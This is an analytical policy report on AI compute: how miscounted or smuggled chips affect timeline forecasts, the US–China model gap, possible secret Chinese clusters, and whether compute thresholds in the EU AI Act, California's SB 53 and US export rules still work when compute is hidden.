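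The remaining 3% comes from interactions between the inputs. Today's compute has a small share even though the model applies any miscount in full, and none of it is offset by fitting to past data. If the true amount could be four times smaller or larger than the estimate, the share would still be only about 4%.

The result depends on how far away the milestone is. An error in the estimate of today's compute shifts the date by the same amount at any distance, while the effect of an error in a growth rate builds up every year. For a milestone that needs only 100 times as much effective compute, going from the low to the high end of the range for either today's compute or compute growth shifts the date by about four and a half months. The range for software progress still shifts it by almost three times as much.

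The model also treats software progress and compute growth as independent. If more chips speed up research, some of the variance the model attributes to software comes from compute growth. Forecasting future chip production would then be more important, but counting the chips that already exist wouldn't be much more important.

### Compute hidden inside the leading developers

The best argument for worrying more about hidden compute is that a few developers set the pace of AI progress, so the number to check is how much compute they have, not the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. Google could have given its AI lab far more chips than outsiders think without changing the world total.

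The table shows how much difference this could make for four of these developers if each one's compute at the end of 2025 was at the top of Epoch AI's interval, and if developers' compute grows 4-fold a year, as OpenAI's has.

| Developer | Median H100e | Top of 90% interval | Shift, compute only | Shift, software 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 2.19 million | 61 days | 28 days |
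| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.72 million | 97 days | 45 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 2.55 million | 126 days | 58 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 1.64 million | 131 days | 61 days |

Even if Google had given DeepMind every AI chip it had running, about 3.4 million H100 equivalents, AI timelines would shift by less than seven months when counting compute alone and by about three months when software is also counted.

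A developer's compute growth is harder to estimate than its current compute. Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, one from electricity use and one from cloud bills, differ by only 6%, which shifts the forecast date by about a week. For the end of 2024, the same methods give 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, so the electricity estimates imply 4.5-fold growth in 2025 and the cloud-bill estimates imply 3.2-fold growth. In the worked model, with the other inputs at their middle values, switching between these growth rates moves the date by almost seven months.

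Developers can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever, and this is where the world total does matter. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and grow 4-fold a year while the world's stock grows 3-fold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. Soon afterward they can grow only as fast as chipmakers produce. If the world had 29% more compute than believed, they would reach that limit later by

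ln(1.29) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.9 years.

The extra time gives the two developers only 29% more compute than they would otherwise have had, so later milestones still move by one to three months.

The most important thing that outsiders can't observe may be how developers divide the chips they are known to have. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, all the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much work in a little over eight days. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training that year. Using all of that half for a single run of 100 days would give

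870,000 × 3.4 × 10¹⁹ × 100 ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

or six times as much as Grok 4. At the growth rates in the last table, a sixfold increase is worth about seven months of combined progress in chips and software, more than any of the miscounts in that table. OpenAI would have to stop its other experiments for those 100 days, which would slow its software progress, but nobody could learn of the decision from a count of its chips.

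## What does hidden compute change in forecasts of the gap between the US and China?

Counting smuggled chips barely changes forecasts for the world as a whole, but it could nearly double the estimate of China's compute. A higher estimate changes the explanation for why Chinese models trail US ones, and therefore the forecast of what happens if China's supply of chips grows or shrinks. It doesn't change the measured size of the lag today, because anyone can test the models.

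### A small error for the world, a large one for China

At the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100e that it had bought legally or designed itself, a round figure between Epoch AI's 1.11 million and ChinaTalk's 1.36 million. Adding the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling interval gives

1.2 million + 0.29 million = 1.49 million H100e

1.2 million + 1.6 million = 2.8 million H100e.

The high total is 1.88 times the low one. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that ratio corresponds to a shift of just over eight months under the date-shift formula. The two totals differ by 1.31 million H100e, which is only 6.5% of the world's stock, and that stock already includes the smuggled chips.

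The 2.5-fold growth rate is an assumption based on world sales, but China's own rate depends on how many chips it smuggles in. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the stock inside China grew from about 680,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.77 million a year later. For 2026, the table adds Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100e and the 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks have reached the mainland.

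| Assumed growth | Rate per year | Time between the low and high totals |
|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | 2.5-fold | 8 months |
| China in 2025 | 2.6-fold | 8 months |
| China in 2026, smuggling at its 2025 pace | 1.79-fold | 13 months |
| China in 2026, no more smuggling | 1.52-fold | 18 months |

At China's slower rates for 2026, the uncertainty about smuggling equals more than a year of growth in compute. Counting rented chips widens the range further. China could use 2.1 million H100e if smuggling and renting are both at the low ends of their intervals, and 4.6 million if both are at the high ends, though they are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

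If software efficiency also improves 3.5-fold a year, regardless of who has the chips, the eight months shrink to three and a half.

The smuggling estimate matters most for predicting the effect of enforcement. Epoch AI's interval for compute smuggled into China in 2025 runs from 189,000 to 1.29 million H100 equivalents, while legal purchases and Huawei's output added about 590,000. Stopping all smuggling that year would have cut China's new compute by 24% at the low end of the interval and by 69% at the high end.

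### From released models back to chips

Analysts can also work backward from what Chinese developers publish. A common rule for the compute in a training run is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was, DeepSeek reported, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴.

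DeepSeek also disclosed 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's processing speed. Running at full 16-bit speed for that long, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the two disclosures agree if utilization was about 33%. This check is useful but not independent, because DeepSeek reported both the tokens and the hours, and outsiders can verify only the parameter count from the public weights. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino suspects that Chinese companies understate their compute because low figures make them look efficient and attract less attention from export-control officials.

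Even an honest disclosure of a training run's compute is little help in estimating the national total. DeepSeek-V3's reported GPU-hours equal 1,160 chips running for 100 days, less than 0.1% of the chips in China. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max would take about 4,400 H100s running for 100 days, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Final training runs use so little of the total that they are equally consistent with a Chinese stock of 1.49 million or 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

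A model's size is weak evidence of how much hardware its developer uses to serve it. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy fills the memory of 20 H200s, but Moonshot could be running ten copies or a thousand.

Usage and prices help to estimate that number. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e produces 0.8 million tokens an hour, so a company that serves a trillion tokens a day needs about 52,000 H100e. If an hour of H100 time costs $2, a million tokens cost $2.50 to produce. A company that charges $0.50 is either at least five times as efficient as ChinaTalk assumes or selling at a loss, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

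Test scores are a worse guide to compute than disclosures, mainly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. The reduction varies a lot between tests. The smaller Qwen models into which DeepSeek distilled its R1 model needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on a set of hard science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. Distillation requires little text, around 4 billion tokens for R1. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

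Better algorithms have a similar effect. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, which performed about as well. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 1.4 between the two releases. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. An analyst who used the usual trend to infer R1's training compute from its scores would have overestimated it about sevenfold.

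Rented chips cause a different error. If a Chinese developer trains a model on chips rented in Malaysia, the model is evidence that the developer had access to compute, but not that the compute was in China.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap give the time since an American model reached the score that a Chinese model has now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for models with public weights, the best of which are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including those in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and those reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests and gives more weight to those that separate strong models from weak ones. *Open-weight AI models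 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of it to measure hacking skills.

| Chinese model | Tests | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
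| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 93 days | Raschka |

The two rows for Kimi K3 differ more than threefold, although both are for the same date. Chinese models do best on well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the public science test GPQA Diamond, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

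The 2.7% gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reports as near parity, is a poor guide to how many months separate the US and China. When all the leading models score above 90%, a difference of a few points can correspond to a lead of many months.

The gap in hacking ability can be wide even when a general index shows a narrow one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 gained full control of a target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20.

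Forecasters also need to estimate how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated this at 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, counting from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. These estimates are longer than the backward-looking lag because American progress had recently sped up. They depend on extending trend lines, so a single strong Chinese release could change them.

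### Why Chinese models trail

A simple calculation tests whether compute alone could explain the lag. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, or 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 9.7 times China's low total and 5.1 times its high one. If each country's leading developer has the same share of its country's chips, and both use equally good software, then

lag = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ (ln 2.5 + ln 3.5).

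The predicted lag for Chinese developers is 12.6 months if smuggling was at the low end and 9.1 months if it was at the high end. The measured average is seven months. Something else must therefore have shortened the lag, by nearly six months if smuggling was low or about two months if it was high.

Distillation could account for all of it, since a threefold saving in compute equals about six months in this model. An unnamed American official said the US government regards distillation as the main reason for China's progress, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also cites analysts who attribute much of the progress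 to efficiency.

China is probably at a disadvantage in talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Delays in releasing models distort measurements of the gap. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so a lag measured from announcement dates is six weeks too short if Chinese developers release their models immediately. scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back even stronger models last summer.

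Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor and doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted by Egan). Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* also found that compute shortages were holding back Chinese companies, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. That estimate fits the chip counts, which are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.77 million for all of China.

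Grunewald estimates that almost half of China's compute is smuggled or rented. If he is right, the present lag shows the effect of leaky export controls, and losing that compute would add nearly four months to the lag in the simple model.

One objection is that China's lag hasn't grown as American companies have pulled ahead in spending. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, calls this surprising in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Hidden compute could explain it. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. China's would have grown 2.1-fold without smuggled chips, but it grew 2.6-fold under the median smuggling estimate, so the gap in compute widened much less than official sales suggest.

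The gap in spending is a stronger argument against the importance of export controls. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones, and estimates that the controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Together these give a 6.4-fold gap in new compute. Removing the price penalty would reduce the gap only to fourfold, a change worth two and a half months. However, Chinese companies may be spending less partly because they can't buy the chips they want, in which case the controls also explain some of the spending gap.

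Others argue that the controls backfire. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how the 2022 ban pushed Chinese developers toward efficient designs and chips from suppliers other than Nvidia. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agree that Chinese hardware has improved but point to major bottlenecks. Production figures so far support Blablová and Rahman's view. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

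RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) avoids part of this dispute by treating the quality of a country's best model separately from its total compute. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, which didn't happen. But it also argued that the US would still be able to use AI more widely. On that view, a short lag between American and Chinese test scores is not evidence that export controls have failed.

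The next year should provide better evidence. If compute is the main cause, Chinese developers with more chips should have better models than those with fewer, and the lag should grow after the November 2026 limits on renting unless smuggling makes up for the loss. If distillation matters most, the lag should grow when American companies restrict access to their models, whatever happens to chip supply. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), a Chinese commentary from December 2026, blames both limited compute and shrinking opportunities for distillation, so the two effects may be hard to separate. The claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking needs evidence that Huawei is producing more than it would have without them. An easier test is whether Chinese developers keep pace while the H200s in Hong Kong stay there.

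tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, consider what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. They separate abilities that China developed itself from those it got from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. A slowdown would leave less new American work to distill, but the smuggled chips would keep running. The more of China's progress comes from hidden compute, the faster it could catch up during a pause.

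### A secret state project

Some forecasters worry that the Chinese government could build a strong AI system in secret. The supply of untracked chips roughly limits how large such a project could be. If it got a quarter of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, it would have 165,000 H100e at the median estimate, with a range from about 73,000 to 400,000. The government could also take chips from Huawei, and a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would add 88,000 H100e.

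At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100e could do 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is over 20 times the estimate for Qwen3-Max but less than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. The largest American site, Colossus 2, is far bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. Even if all 660,000 smuggled H100e were in one building, they would have little more than half the compute of Colossus 2.

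Gathering 100,000 chips would be hard because most known purchases are small. One gray-market dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and at 300 each it would take about 333 orders. A single channel like the alleged Supermicro scheme could supply that many, though at a greater risk of discovery.

Scattered chips are less useful for training because they must combine their corrections to the model after each step. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per correction, the corrections total 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link between cities. The training step itself may take only a few seconds. Developers can combine the corrections less often, but the model then learns less from each step.

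Quartz reports plans to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China, or about 3,200 per site. If they are all H100s, one site could do 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, compared with 3.9 × 10²⁶ if all the chips were in one cluster. The scattered chips would still be nearly as good as a single cluster for serving users, running small experiments or generating training data.

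Nobody has publicly identified such a project. How much this should reassure a forecaster depends on the chance that someone would have noticed it. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 10% chance that China has a secret cluster of 100,000 H100e. If it exists, there is a 60% chance that a credible public report appears within a year. If it doesn't exist, there is still a 5% chance of a mistaken report. These probabilities are only illustrative. After a year without a report, Bayes' rule gives

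(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

The absence of a report cuts the probability by more than half. With other assumptions it means much less:

| Secret cluster | Initial probability | Chance of a report if it exists | Probability after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 10% | 60% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 H100e | 10% | 20% | 8.6% |
| 10,000 H100e | 30% | 10% | 29% |

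A 60% chance that a large cluster would be publicly reported may be too high an estimate for China. Analysts have mapped few Chinese sites, and even a large building full of AI chips can pass for an ordinary commercial data center. ChinaTalk notes that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace. A cluster of 10,000 H100e is much harder to spot, so a year without reports is almost no evidence that one doesn't exist.

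Under the original assumptions, a credible report of a secret project would raise the probability from 10% to 57%, a much larger change than silence produces. The increase is limited because false alarms are possible and secret projects are rare to begin with. A second year of silence would lower the 4.5% to 1.9% if it were independent of the first. The two years usually aren't independent, because a disguise that worked for one year will probably work for the next, so the forecaster should stay closer to 4.5% unless analysts have started looking in new places or with better tools.

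## Do rules based on compute thresholds still work when compute is hidden?

Rules based on compute thresholds still work for developers that comply, because a developer can count the compute in its own training runs even if nobody knows how many chips its country has. Limits on how much compute a country may hold depend much more on knowing that number. Neither type of rule is enough to catch an undeclared developer, because the compute that analysts can't trace is far more than a regulated training run needs.

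### The rules and who supplies the numbers

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Who has to know the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP in training | In force since January 2026 | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute and a dollar amount | Signed December 2025 | Developer |
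| US H200 rule, chip limits | Speed and memory bandwidth of one chip | In force since January 2026 | Exporter and a testing lab |
| US H200 rule, volume limit | Half of US shipments | In force since January 2026 | Exporter |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 49,901 H100e per country | Withdrawn May 2025 | US government |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must test it for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold was still 10²⁵ after amendments to the law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to those amendments, lists no change to it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models,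 restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Its main transparency duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million (*Landmark laws for AI transparency*). As a bill, New York's RAISE Act also combined a compute threshold with a dollar threshold (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*).

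Export controls mostly set thresholds for a single chip. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 scores

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

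while a B200 scores about 40,000. An independent American lab must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves the country, so nobody needs to know how many chips China has to decide whether a chip qualifies. But a limit on each chip doesn't limit the total. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong all meet it, and together they could do 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

The same rule therefore also caps exports of each chip to China at half of its US shipments. The exporter supplies both numbers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to check them routinely. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank IFP, estimates that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. By May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, which is within that range.

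Even when followed exactly, this limit is a poor guide to China's holdings because it leaves out smuggled H200s and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Diversion could even raise the limit. If a front company in the United States buys 1,000 H200s, supposedly for use there, and secretly sends them to China, the exporter's American total rises by 1,000, which allows another 500 legal exports to China.

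### What would have happened to the country caps

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to limit holdings of compute. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that most countries could each have imported up to 49,901 H100e in total through 2027. Close allies would have had no cap, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.

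The United States would have had to enforce these caps by counting exports, but an export record doesn't show whether a chip stayed where it was delivered. The buyer in the Supermicro case was reportedly a Thai company, and the servers it allegedly bought contained about 141,000 H100e, almost three times the cap that would have applied to Thailand. If most of the servers went on to China, as prosecutors allege, an export count would have been much too high for Thailand and much too low for China.

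The caps also had an exemption for small orders. A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100e without a license, and these chips didn't count toward the country's cap. Thirty buyers ordering the maximum could have imported

30 × 1,699 = 50,970 H100e,

which would have more than doubled the country's legal total. To enforce the exemption, officials would have needed to know whether the 30 companies were really independent, and smugglers routinely use front companies to hide exactly that.

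The November 2026 rule on remote access has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the exporter knows. An exporter may not realize that it needs a license if it doesn't know who rents the chips or if its customer lies about who does.

### How developers count their own compute

A developer has much better information about a training run than any outsider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest two ways to calculate it. One uses the hardware:

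training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

The other method estimates the number of operations from the model's size and training data, usually by assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Developers have to count more than the main training run. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests, and the compute that trained a "parent" model whose outputs it uses for distillation. The last exception matters a great deal because two models with similar abilities, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, are probably on opposite sides of the EU threshold. R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 perhaps 4 × 10²⁵.

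The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is within 30% of the true figure, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. This error is small in practice compared with the growth in compute used to train the leading models, which IFP says has been about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs grow by 30% in two months.

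None of these calculations uses the size of the national stock. Whether China had 1.5 million or 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 makes no difference to what Alibaba or OpenAI should report about a particular model.

### How many chips it takes to cross a threshold

An H100 at 40% utilization does about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so

10²⁵ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 2,900 H100s

and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000. The table also includes 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose and applies some lighter duties. The costs assume that an hour on an H100 costs $2 to $4. IFP puts the median rental price of an H200, which has the same processor, at about $4 at the end of 2025.

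| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power | Cost to rent | Runs that a million H100e could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 0.03 MW | $140,000–$280,000 | 34,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | $14–28 million | 340 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | $140–280 million | 34 |

The run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 2,300 chips at 50% utilization and 3,900 at 30%. The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic could cross the threshold with about half as many chips.

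The untraced stock outside China was 3.36 million H100e at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million H100e would remain unaccounted for after a more careful search for owners. Even if 99% of the 3.36 million belonged to ordinary cloud companies and other harmless owners, the remaining 33,600 would be enough for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP or 11 runs of 10²⁵.

Better chip counts can't close a gap this large. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 2,900 chips, and the standard error on the estimate of 3.36 million is about 0.7 million, or 240 times that number. To notice 2,900 chips missing from a world stock of 20 million, analysts would have to know the total to within 0.015%. Their estimates of Nvidia's sales alone have been off by 7% or more.

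### Finding a developer that doesn't report

An undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP draws 3 MW, which is also below the 10 MW at which satellite searches have worked. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP draws 29 MW, well above that level. The developer could keep the larger run below 10 MW by using 10,000 H100s, but it would then take 293 days.

If the developer releases its model, regulators have much more to work with. If the weights are public, the main unknown is the amount of training data. The main training run of DeepSeek's V3, for example, would have crossed the EU threshold at

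10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 45 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens. An investigator who doubted that figure would need evidence that DeepSeek had used three times as much data, which is a far narrower question than how many chips it owns. The Commission can also demand documents from the developer and test the model.

The EU's duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market. A model that nobody outside the developer uses can still count if the developer uses it to provide a service to others. A secret foreign project that offers nothing in Europe is mostly not covered by the law, so finding it would be a job for intelligence agencies.

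*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its new powers took effect. In comments published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. That would give the unit about two to seven people per developer, which is reasonable for checking companies that come forward but leaves little time to search for others.

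The fines would also do little to deter a hidden developer. A company with no declared turnover would face at most €15 million, about the cost of renting the chips for a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An established company has much more to lose, because it could be fined 3% of its turnover and shut out of the European market.

### Setting a threshold when the measurements are wrong

A regulator with an uncertain estimate can make two mistakes. It can miss a dangerous run, or it can impose costly duties on a harmless one. If p is the probability that a run is dangerous, regulating it is worthwhile when

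p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

This means that the regulator should act when p is greater than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a dangerous run is as bad as acting against a safe one, the regulator should act when the run is more likely dangerous than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the regulator should act once the probability that the run is dangerous reaches 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

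Suppose that runs are dangerous if they actually use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the lowest estimate at which the regulator should act, assuming that estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor.

| 90% range of the error | Both mistakes cost the same | A miss costs 9 times as much | A miss costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% either way | 10 × 10²⁴ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
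| Twofold either way | 10 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold either way | 10 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The top row is close to what the EU gets from developers, and the other rows are more like an outsider's estimate. A regulator that relies on developers' own figures therefore needs only a small safety margin. The margins are calculated as if runs just above the threshold were as common as runs just below it. In practice smaller runs are more common, so the margins should be a little narrower.

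A safety margin helps when a developer reports honestly but imprecisely, not when it reports nothing. Halving the EU threshold would add paperwork for honest developers, but an undeclared developer would ignore the lower threshold just as easily. The change would also halve the number of hidden chips needed to break the rule in 100 days, from about 2,900 to 1,500.

Regulators can also limit the harm when a compute threshold covers a model it shouldn't or misses one it should cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. These corrections make the exact threshold matter less than it would in a rule without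 exceptions.

### Better algorithms make small stocks matter more

By one estimate cited earlier, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 10²⁵ in 27 months. The number of H100s needed to finish the run in 100 days would fall from 29,000 to 10,000 and then to 2,900. After one year, the developer's site would shrink to the 10 MW limit of satellite searches, and a million untraced H100e could support 97 such runs, up from 34.

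Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a measure stops working. They argue that detecting hidden facilities will reach that point before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does, which is a problem for treaties as well as national laws. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

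The EU has to update its threshold when necessary to reflect progress in algorithms and hardware, but whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models, the threshold should rise, because the largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If it is meant to cover any model that could help someone do serious harm, the threshold should fall, because training such a model takes less compute each year. A falling threshold would eventually cover thousands of ordinary developers, but it would still miss developers whose compute is hidden.

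High thresholds can still be useful because a large, well-known developer will usually be the first to reach a new ability. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can do 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about one-fifteenth as much. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, governments would have about two and a half years to prepare before the hidden cluster could match the model. They might have far less time, as R1's quick arrival after o1 suggests. A hidden developer can also start from a stronger model's outputs or from public weights.

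### Tests, size and spending as alternatives

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the Commission's research service, recommend saving the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. A capability threshold would treat R1 and o1 the same if they have the same abilities. It also works on any model the regulator can obtain, whether the developer trained it on declared, rented or smuggled chips.

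Another report for the same service, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes measuring how widely people use a model. This makes sense for harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but it doesn't help with a secret model, which has almost no users.

Revenue and spending are easier to check than compute, because companies already report them for tax and to investors. A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but it can exempt a dangerous developer too. Renting enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million to $280 million, which a well-funded startup could pay long before it had $500 million in revenue. A threshold for spending on compute would cover that startup, but neither threshold would cover a government project, which has no revenue and can keep its budget secret.

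The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they can apply before a model exists. Regulators can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and by then the developer may already be using it or someone may have stolen it. Developers have to reserve chips before a large training run, so they can usually predict whether it will cross the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the Commission's guidelines make this point. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

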